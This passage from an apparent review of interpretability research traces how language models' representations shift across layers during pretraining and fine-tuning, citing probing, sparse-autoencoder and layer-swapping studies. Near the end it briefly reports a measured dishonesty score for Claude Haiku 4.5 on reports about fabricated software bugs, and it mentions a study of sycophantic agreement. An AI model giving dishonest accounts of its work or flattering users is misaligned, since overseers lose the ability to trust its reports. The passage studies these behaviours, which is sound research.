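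Before training, the first layer had the largest share. Random weights can't represent the meaning of a sentence, but some neurons happen to respond to particular words. The first layer's share was even larger at step 1,000. By step 100,000, the share was still high in the first layers, but it now fell to its lowest point at layer 10 and then rose to two peaks in later layers. The distribution hardly changed after that. Riemenschneider and Frank found the same trend in a version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters.

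A layer's share of the top 500 neurons can fall even if its own neurons score as high as before. Suppose 200 neurons in the first layer score 0.7 at both checkpoints and make up 40% of the list at the first. If 500 neurons in the middle layers later reach 0.8, they fill the list and leave no room for the first layer. The shift therefore shows that the middle layers gained good concept neurons, but not that the first layer lost any.

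The middle layers also gained neurons that respond to the same concept in different languages. The overlap between languages grew mostly in layers 10 to 17, and by the end about a sixth of the best 500 neurons were the same for any two languages. To test what these neurons do, the researchers fixed the neurons for a concept in Spanish at their typical activation while the model wrote text without a prompt. At step 10,000 the model mostly wrote Spanish, but by step 400,000 it stayed on the topic while mostly writing English.

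This shows that the neurons affect what the model writes, and that their role changed during training. It doesn't show at what depth the model uses a concept, because the researchers fixed neurons in all layers at once.

Probes for the language of a text got worse in the lower layers of BLOOM-560M during training. At step 1,000, they could identify the language well after every layer. At step 400,000, accuracy was only 57% after the first layer. It rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then recovered to its earlier level in the last layers. A depth centre for language identity would therefore probably have risen because accuracy fell in the lower layers, without any gain in the upper ones.

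The language became harder for a linear probe to identify from the first-layer vectors, but the information may still have been there. The model splits the text into the same tokens at both checkpoints, so a first-layer vector that still identifies its token contains as much information about the language as before.

### Where errors do the most damage

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) calculated a depth centre from interventions. They studied three Pythia models, OLMo-1B, and three models that fill in hidden words. For each model, they chose eight checkpoints and the MLP outputs of six layers, including the first and last.

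They split each MLP output into components, using four standard methods of matrix factorisation, and kept only some of them. A mask gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty for keeping too much. They then put the simplified output back into the model at the position of the prediction and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. If K₀ to K₅ are the divergences at the six layers, the depth centre is

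depth centre = (0·K₀ + 0.2·K₁ + 0.4·K₂ + 0.6·K₃ + 0.8·K₄ + 1·K₅) / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K₅)

The centre is 0 if all the damage comes from the first layer and 1 if it all comes from the last. The masks were fitted in three ways: to reconstruct the MLP output, to preserve the information a trained linear translator could extract from it, or to preserve the model's own predictions. The table gives the change in the centre from the first checkpoint to the last.

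| Model | Reconstruct the output | Preserve the translator's predictions | Preserve the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | +0.27 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-160M | +0.34 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
| OLMo-1B | +0.58 | +0.48 | +0.38 |
| EuroBERT-210M | +0.38 | +0.35 | +0.22 |
| EuroBERT-610M | +0.44 | +0.36 | +0.28 |
| ModernCamemBERT | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

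With masks fitted for reconstruction, the centre moved towards later layers in six of the seven models, and with masks fitted to the translator, it did so in all seven. We can convert these shifts directly into layers only for Pythia-70M, which has six layers and where +0.27 corresponds to 1.35 layers. With masks fitted to the model's own predictions, which relate most directly to what the model uses, the centre moved later in only four models.

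For small errors, Bernas and colleagues show that the divergence is approximately

K ≈ ½ · λ · R

where R is the average squared error of the simplified output and λ is how sensitive the prediction is to errors in those directions. The centre can therefore move later because the model has become more sensitive to its later layers, or because their outputs have become harder to simplify. Only the greater sensitivity would suggest that the model relies more on those layers.

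The centre can also rise without the effect growing at any layer. If errors at the first and last layers each cause a divergence of 0.02, and errors at the other layers cause none, the centre is 0.5. If the first layer's divergence then falls to 0.01 and the last layer's stays the same, the centre rises to 0.67. Something like this seems to have happened in EuroBERT-210M. With reconstruction masks, the damage tended to shrink during training at every layer tested, yet the centre rose by 0.38, so the damage from early layers must have shrunk more.

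The interventions act at the position of the prediction, so they also miss an important part of what early layers do elsewhere. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add facts about the Space Needle at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies them from there. A later centre may therefore mean only that the position of the prediction depends relatively less on its own early MLPs.

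### Readable earlier but used later?

The falling centre in XLM-R and the rising centres in Bernas's models could result from the same process. Suppose a model computes grammatical number at layer 9 halfway through training and uses it at layer 10 to choose a verb. By the end of training, it computes number at layer 5 and uses it at layer 11. The layer where probes first detect number would then fall from 9 to 5, while the layer where interventions most affect the verb would rise from 10 to 11.

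A model could benefit if information moved to earlier layers during training. In the two-fact questions that Biran and colleagues studied, for example, identifying the first entity earlier would leave more layers for looking up the second fact.

However, the evidence doesn't establish that this happens. The probes test particular properties, while the interventions disturb everything in an MLP output that affects the next prediction, including word frequency. The seven models in the intervention study also don't include the one whose probes showed the clearest fall. When the masks preserve the model's own predictions, the centre doesn't move in a consistent direction.

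Readability moved to lower layers for some properties in XLM-R, moved to higher layers for others in BERT, and spread into the middle layers for concepts in BLOOM. These results don't contradict each other, since different properties may well move in different directions. A single trend for the whole network would hide those differences.

### Following individual features

Tracking individual features could show whether the information that disappears from one layer is the same information that appears in another. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features between successive checkpoints of the same layer if the features were active on similar tokens (a correlation of at least 0.5).

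Here, a persistent carrier is a feature that remained stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 and the larger one had 49. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the smaller model's persistent carriers were already present, compared with 59% of the larger model's.

To find out whether the models use these features, they removed all of them from the four layers at once and measured the increase in loss, in nats:

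| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad features that did not persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrower features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The persistent features mattered most in both models, but in Pythia-160M the 95% intervals were wide (0.51 to 1.26 for the carriers and 0.27 to 0.90 for the similar features), so the difference between the two groups could be small. Nearly all of the effect in Pythia-160M came from 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to fragments of characters or encoding errors. Removing the other 32, which included features for discourse markers and word endings, had an average effect close to zero.

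A second experiment replaced each carrier's final direction with its direction at step 1,000. Loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when the features were removed entirely. Stecher and colleagues infer that what a feature responds to settles early, while its direction develops over the rest of training. The rotating directions in BERT are consistent with this inference.

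Part of the contrast comes from how the features were chosen. A feature counts as persistent only if it keeps responding to similar tokens, so its responses have to look stable, but its direction doesn't have to be. The replacement also needs a control with random directions, because any direction that later layers no longer respond to might do as much harm.

This replacement puts each feature back into the same layer with an older direction, so it doesn't test migration. The matching can't detect migration either. If a feature for plural nouns disappeared from layer 8 and a similar one appeared at layer 5, the method would record a loss at layer 8 and an unrelated new feature at layer 5. The carriers did stay in their layers, but the researchers selected them for staying, and they make up only 2% of the features active in the final Pythia-160M. Researchers could use the same autoencoders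 for a better test if they also compared the features' responses between layers.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one crosscoder on several checkpoints. Each feature then has its own direction at every checkpoint. They studied three models with about a billion parameters, Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, on tasks that require a verb to agree with its subject. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated the indirect effect, which is how much switching the feature off would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. A feature's relative effect at checkpoint c is

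relative effect at c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over all checkpoints)

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on these tasks rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The researchers compared features after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
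| "man", mostly as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for word fragments tended to be important early, and more general features later. The values are relative, so they don't measure a feature's absolute importance. A feature with a tiny effect could have a value of 0.99 if it had almost no effect before.

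Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders only on the middle layer of each model. They can tell when the preposition feature appeared in that layer, but a lower layer might have represented prepositions since the first billion tokens of training. The "-ans" feature might have lost importance because another layer took over its role, or because it was no longer useful to the model.

A crosscoder trained on several layers at several checkpoints could track a feature across both depth and training. If a feature migrated from layer 9 to layer 5, we would expect its decoder vector to be long at layer 9 in the early checkpoint and at layer 5 in the late one. But Demou and colleagues found that decoder vectors can be long at nearly every layer even when a crosscoder detects the feature from only two. Decoder lengths could therefore suggest what to test, but we would still need interventions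 to show which layers compute the feature.

### An experiment that would show migration

A convincing experiment would locate, at every checkpoint, the layers that write a property and the layers that read it. Grammatical number is a good property to test because phrases such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets" differ in little besides number but require different verb forms.

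To find the layers that write grammatical number, researchers could patch the output of one layer's attention or MLP at the noun from one sentence into the other, and measure the change in the model's preference between "is" and "are". To find the layers that read it, they could give a single layer the vector from the other sentence as input while leaving the residual stream unchanged, so that any effect must come through that layer. They would also need to train new probes at every checkpoint, because the directions keep rotating, and analyze each token position separately to avoid mistaking copying between positions for migration between layers.

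Suppose that at an early checkpoint, replacing layer 9's output changes the preference by 4 nats and replacing layer 5's changes it by 0.2. If layer 9's effect is 0.2 nats and layer 5's is 4 at the end of training, the writing of grammatical number has moved to layer 5. If both effects are 4 nats, both layers now write it. Researchers should report these effects for every layer, because a depth centre would fall in both cases and so couldn't distinguish them. They should also replace several layers' outputs together, since later layers can compensate for a single change.

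This would show that the work had moved, but not whether the upper layer helped the lower one learn it. To test that, researchers could continue training two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, removing number from layer 9's output throughout in one of them. If layer 5 learns number equally fast in both copies, it doesn't need layer 9's version. In a third copy, they could freeze layers 1 to 8. If layer 9 keeps writing number in that copy but stops in the one trained without interventions, it probably stops because a lower layer has taken over. Each comparison would need several training runs, since the results of Billa's experiment with frozen layers varied with the random seed.

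## What does fine-tuning change, and at which depths?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Researchers usually fine-tuned older models such as BERT on one labelled task. Developers of today's assistants put a pretrained base model through several stages of post-training, typically including supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights, researchers can compare the two layer by layer.

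### Upper layers in BERT and its successors

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on three tasks: natural language inference, finding answers to questions in a passage, and dependency parsing. It compared each layer with the same layer of the base model by representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA takes the vectors of the same 5,000 tokens from both models, computes the cosine for every pair of tokens within each model, and correlates the two lists. Like CKA, RSA does not detect a rotation of all the vectors together. It also does not detect a shift of every cosine by the same amount. If three pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.8, 0.4 and 0 afterwards, the score is still 1.

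On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning hardly changed the lowest layers, but the depth at which the models diverged from the base model depended on the task. The inference model's second-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 with the base model. The question-answering model stayed close to the base model up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The inference and question-answering models changed more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia. Probes for eight linguistic properties lost at most 2.9 points, so the models kept most of the grammar that the probes could detect.

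Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. Accuracy on natural language inference dropped noticeably only when the freezing reached the last two layers, whereas question answering got worse once three or fewer layers could change. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the model these tasks by changing only a few upper layers, though the lower layers may still change when they aren't frozen.

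*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) used CKA to compare the layers of a tuned model with each other, at the token position whose final vector the classifier uses. In an untuned ALBERT model, similarity declined gradually with distance between layers. After fine-tuning, the layers formed two blocks, roughly the first 10 and the last 14. Layers were similar within each block but not between blocks. ALBERT and RoBERTa both showed such blocks on nearly all of the twelve tasks. The top layers of these models often added little to performance. A RoBERTa model tuned to classify reviews scored 95.5 without its last four layers, compared with 96.1 with them.

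ELECTRA, which learns during pretraining to detect replaced words, mostly lacked the blocks and did badly when even one or two of its top layers were removed. The effect of fine-tuning thus depends on the pretraining as well as the new task. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning pushed apart examples with different labels but otherwise largely preserved their arrangement.

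### Base models and their post-trained versions

Post-training changes almost every weight, usually by a small amount. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found that all 291 weight tensors in Llama 3.1 8B changed. In all eight configurations it examined, the cosine similarity between a layer's weights before and after post-training was above 0.99. A cosine of 0.99 still allows a change perpendicular to the original weights and 14% as large. The average relative change ranged from 0.6% in Mistral v0.3 to 11–16% in the Llama 3.2 series. *DOCS* (2025), using a different measure, also found high similarity for every matrix in Yi-1.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

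These changes also occur below the top layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports larger average changes in MLPs than in attention across the layers of three Llama models. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that how much the weights changed at a relative depth of 0.6 correlated with the change in accuracy. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that the unembedding matrix stayed virtually the same in Gemma 2 2B but changed substantially in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

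As in BERT, fine-tuning changes the vectors more on the kind of input it targets. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version. Corresponding layers were similar at all depths on web text, but the later layers were much less similar on prompts that test whether a model follows instructions.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the token position. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus models, CKA between the base and post-trained versions was at least 0.97 at the positions of the text. At the position where the answer forms, the medians were 0.65 to 0.85. Gemma 3 changed more, with medians of 0.80 to 0.83 at the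 text positions and 0.20 to 0.31 at the answer position.

Laubrock warns that CKA is biased upwards here because he had only 238 texts, while each vector had about 4,000 entries. Two unrelated sets of 238 vectors spread evenly over 4,000 directions would score about 0.94. Real vectors spread over far fewer directions, so the bias is smaller. Even so, the contrast between positions is better evidence than the high scores.

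He also trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. He measured success by

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where AUC is the probability of ranking a random AI text above a random human one, and z converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means chance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a negative value means that the ranking is reversed. At the text positions, switching models cost at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the answer position, the loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third. Many probes on the longer texts were already at the maximum d′, which could hide a loss, but on short chat messages the largest loss at the text positions was still only 0.16.

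The models' own answers changed mostly during supervised fine-tuning. On textbook summaries, the d′ of Apertus's answers fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at this stage and hardly changed afterwards. In OLMo 2, it fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and ended at −0.44 after the later stages. The later stages still affect other properties, such as the effective dimension that Li and colleagues measured.

Post-training also leaves some mechanisms largely in place. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that, after instruction tuning, the heads that retrieve answers in Llama 3.1 8B had barely changed, but the heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt had stronger effects. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared five model pairs and found no consistent change in how similar the components for subject-verb agreement are across languages.

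One result looks as if instruction tuning moved task processing to later layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used activation patching to find the layers where a task transfers best from one prompt template to another. These were layers 12 to 18 in a Llama base model and 24 to 32 in its instruction-tuned version. However, average recovery was below 30% in both models, so these peaks may be weak evidence of where most of the processing happens.

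### Reactions to the user's message

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with its post-trained version using the Jacobian lens. In two versions of a prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", in a layer 58% of the way through the network, the lens showed "safe" and "maximum" in the post-trained model for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The post-trained model evidently represented whether the dose was safe before it reached the end of the user's message.

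To test this more systematically, Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and a post-trained model nine prompts in which a user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help. They chose four words for a sympathetic reaction, including "sorry" and "grief", and took the median rank of these words over the middle layers at every token. They compared the best rank during the user's message with the best rank during the reply. The words ranked high in both models during the reply. During the user's message, they ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the base model.

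The proposed explanation is that a post-trained model no longer has to predict what the user will write, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare its reply. The lens could also account for part of the difference. A lens is computed from a model's derivatives, and post-training may strengthen the path from an existing representation to the word "sorry". If each model had its own lens, applying each lens to the other model's vectors would help separate a change in the vectors from a change in how later layers respond to them.

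These results are compatible with Laubrock's high CKA at text positions. The lens directions accounted for only a small share of the variance in Claude's concept vectors, and CKA can stay high when such a small component changes. If vectors vary equally in 20 directions and fine-tuning adds a twenty-first with the same variance, CKA falls only from 1 to 0.98.

When the base and post-trained models were told not to think of something while copying a sentence, the lens still showed the forbidden concept in both. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of these trials for the post-trained model and 17% for the base model. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its failure, but they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, causes them.

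Another experiment gives causal evidence that fine-tuning can put useful representations in the middle layers. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, then tested it without asking for them. Its average dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection from the middle layers raised the score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model's score at 0.25.

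### Late differences with earlier causes

The size of the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' vectors at some depth doesn't show which weights caused it. Similar early vectors therefore don't establish that fine-tuning leaves the early and middle layers intact, though they have encouraged that view. Suppose fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds an extra 0.1 along some direction. If each later layer still increases the component along that direction by 20%, the difference grows to 3.8 after another twenty layers. The vectors then differ most near the top, although the upper layers have the same weights in both models.

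ALBERT's layers share their weights, so fine-tuning can't change the upper layers' weights more than the lower ones'. Yet Phang and colleagues found that the tuned model's vectors resembled the base model's in the early layers but not in the later ones. The difference must build up with depth, or arise because the same changed weights act on different inputs at each layer.

Swapping vectors between a base model and its tuned version can show that an important difference is present by a given layer, but doesn't by itself identify the layer that produced it. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces the vectors at one layer of a base model with those of a preference-tuned version, or the reverse, and treats the resulting change in the model's preference between two answers as that layer's contribution. But the vector after layer 20 contains what every layer up to 20 has added. In *Neural Geometry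 as a Learning Signal* (2026), replacing a base model's vectors with the tuned model's along just 16 directions at layer 18 recovered 91–94% of the tuned model's performance. The important difference therefore lay in a few directions by layer 18, but any earlier layer could have produced it.

### Exchanging layers between two models

A better test combines the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of the other. There are four combinations, and in the simplest cases they clearly separate the possible causes. Here the numbers are invented scores for how strongly a model prefers a newly learned answer:

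| Where fine-tuning had its effect | Base below, base above | Base below, tuned above | Tuned below, base above | Tuned below, tuned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper layers only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lower layers only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both, each needing the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B and seven models derived from it. He ran each pair on the same prompts until their top predictions first differed, then measured Y, the score of the tuned model's token minus that of the base model's token. With the lower layers named first and B and D for base and tuned, the interaction is

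C = [Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)] − [Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of tuned upper layers when the lower layers are also tuned, and the second is their effect when the lower layers come from the base model. C is 0 in the first two rows of the table and 4 in the third. Rearranging the terms shows that C also measures how much the effect of tuned lower layers depends on the upper layers, so it can't show whether the upper or lower layers contribute more.

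With the boundary between lower and upper layers at layer 19 of 32, the interaction C ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2, a model tuned on mathematics, to 2.20 for the final version of Tülu 3. On mathematical prompts, OpenMath2's upper layers raised Y by 3.43 on top of the base model's lower layers and by 3.28 on top of their own, so most of what the upper layers had learned evidently worked without changes to the lower ones. Tülu's interaction was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.73 after preference optimisation, so its upper and lower layers came to depend more on each other.

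In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned upper layers raised Y by an average of 2.44 when combined with the tuned lower layers, but by only 0.76 when combined with the base model's lower layers. The effect was larger with the tuned lower layers in all five pairs, wherever Zhou placed the boundary between lower and upper layers, from 40% of the depth to the last layer. He chose positions where the models disagree, which probably exaggerates the difference between the two effects. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the difference was 56% as large.

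In a controlled experiment, Zhou trained two groups of models to give identical answers in four formats, including JSON and reversed text. One group received ordinary instructions, and the other received made-up codes such as "::DAX::". The codes increased C by 5.56 in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because lower layers had to learn what the codes meant. But C remained negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes, so learning a new code does not always make the upper layers more effective with their own lower layers.

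Laubrock's results show more directly that early weights can matter. On the textbook summaries, he exchanged the first eight of Apertus's 32 layers between the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning:

| First 8 layers | Last 24 layers | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.59 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 |

The tuned lower layers reduced d′ by 0.93 or 0.63, depending on the layers above them. The tuned upper layers increased it in both cases. In OLMo 2, the first six tuned layers were enough to produce the full decline.

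These combined models can behave in ways that neither original does. In Apertus, 6 of 18 combinations scored reliably outside the range of the two originals. On chat messages, using the base model's first eight layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using only the tuned model's first eight layers didn't produce it. The depth at which fine-tuning has its effect also depends on the task. When fine-tuning improved judgments of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the weights responsible for the improvement were in the middle layers.

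To find which token positions were involved, Laubrock exchanged vectors at only part of the prompt. At layer 16, exchanging the text vectors had no effect in either model, while exchanging the question and answer-cue vectors transferred the change. But in the lower layers of Apertus, inserting the tuned model's text vectors into the base model transferred 22–46% of the difference, even though CKA at those positions was high. High CKA in early layers therefore does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning left the representation intact.

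In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, then exchanged the keys and values that attention reads from earlier positions between the tuned and base models, at all layers together. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the base model when it read the tuned model's keys and values for the prompt. Skills such as extracting records into JSON mostly did not, because they depended on the tuned weights while the model was writing its answer. Much of the transfer came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were identical in every training example. The tuned models relied less on the stored keys and values when training used higher learning rates or updated all the weights.
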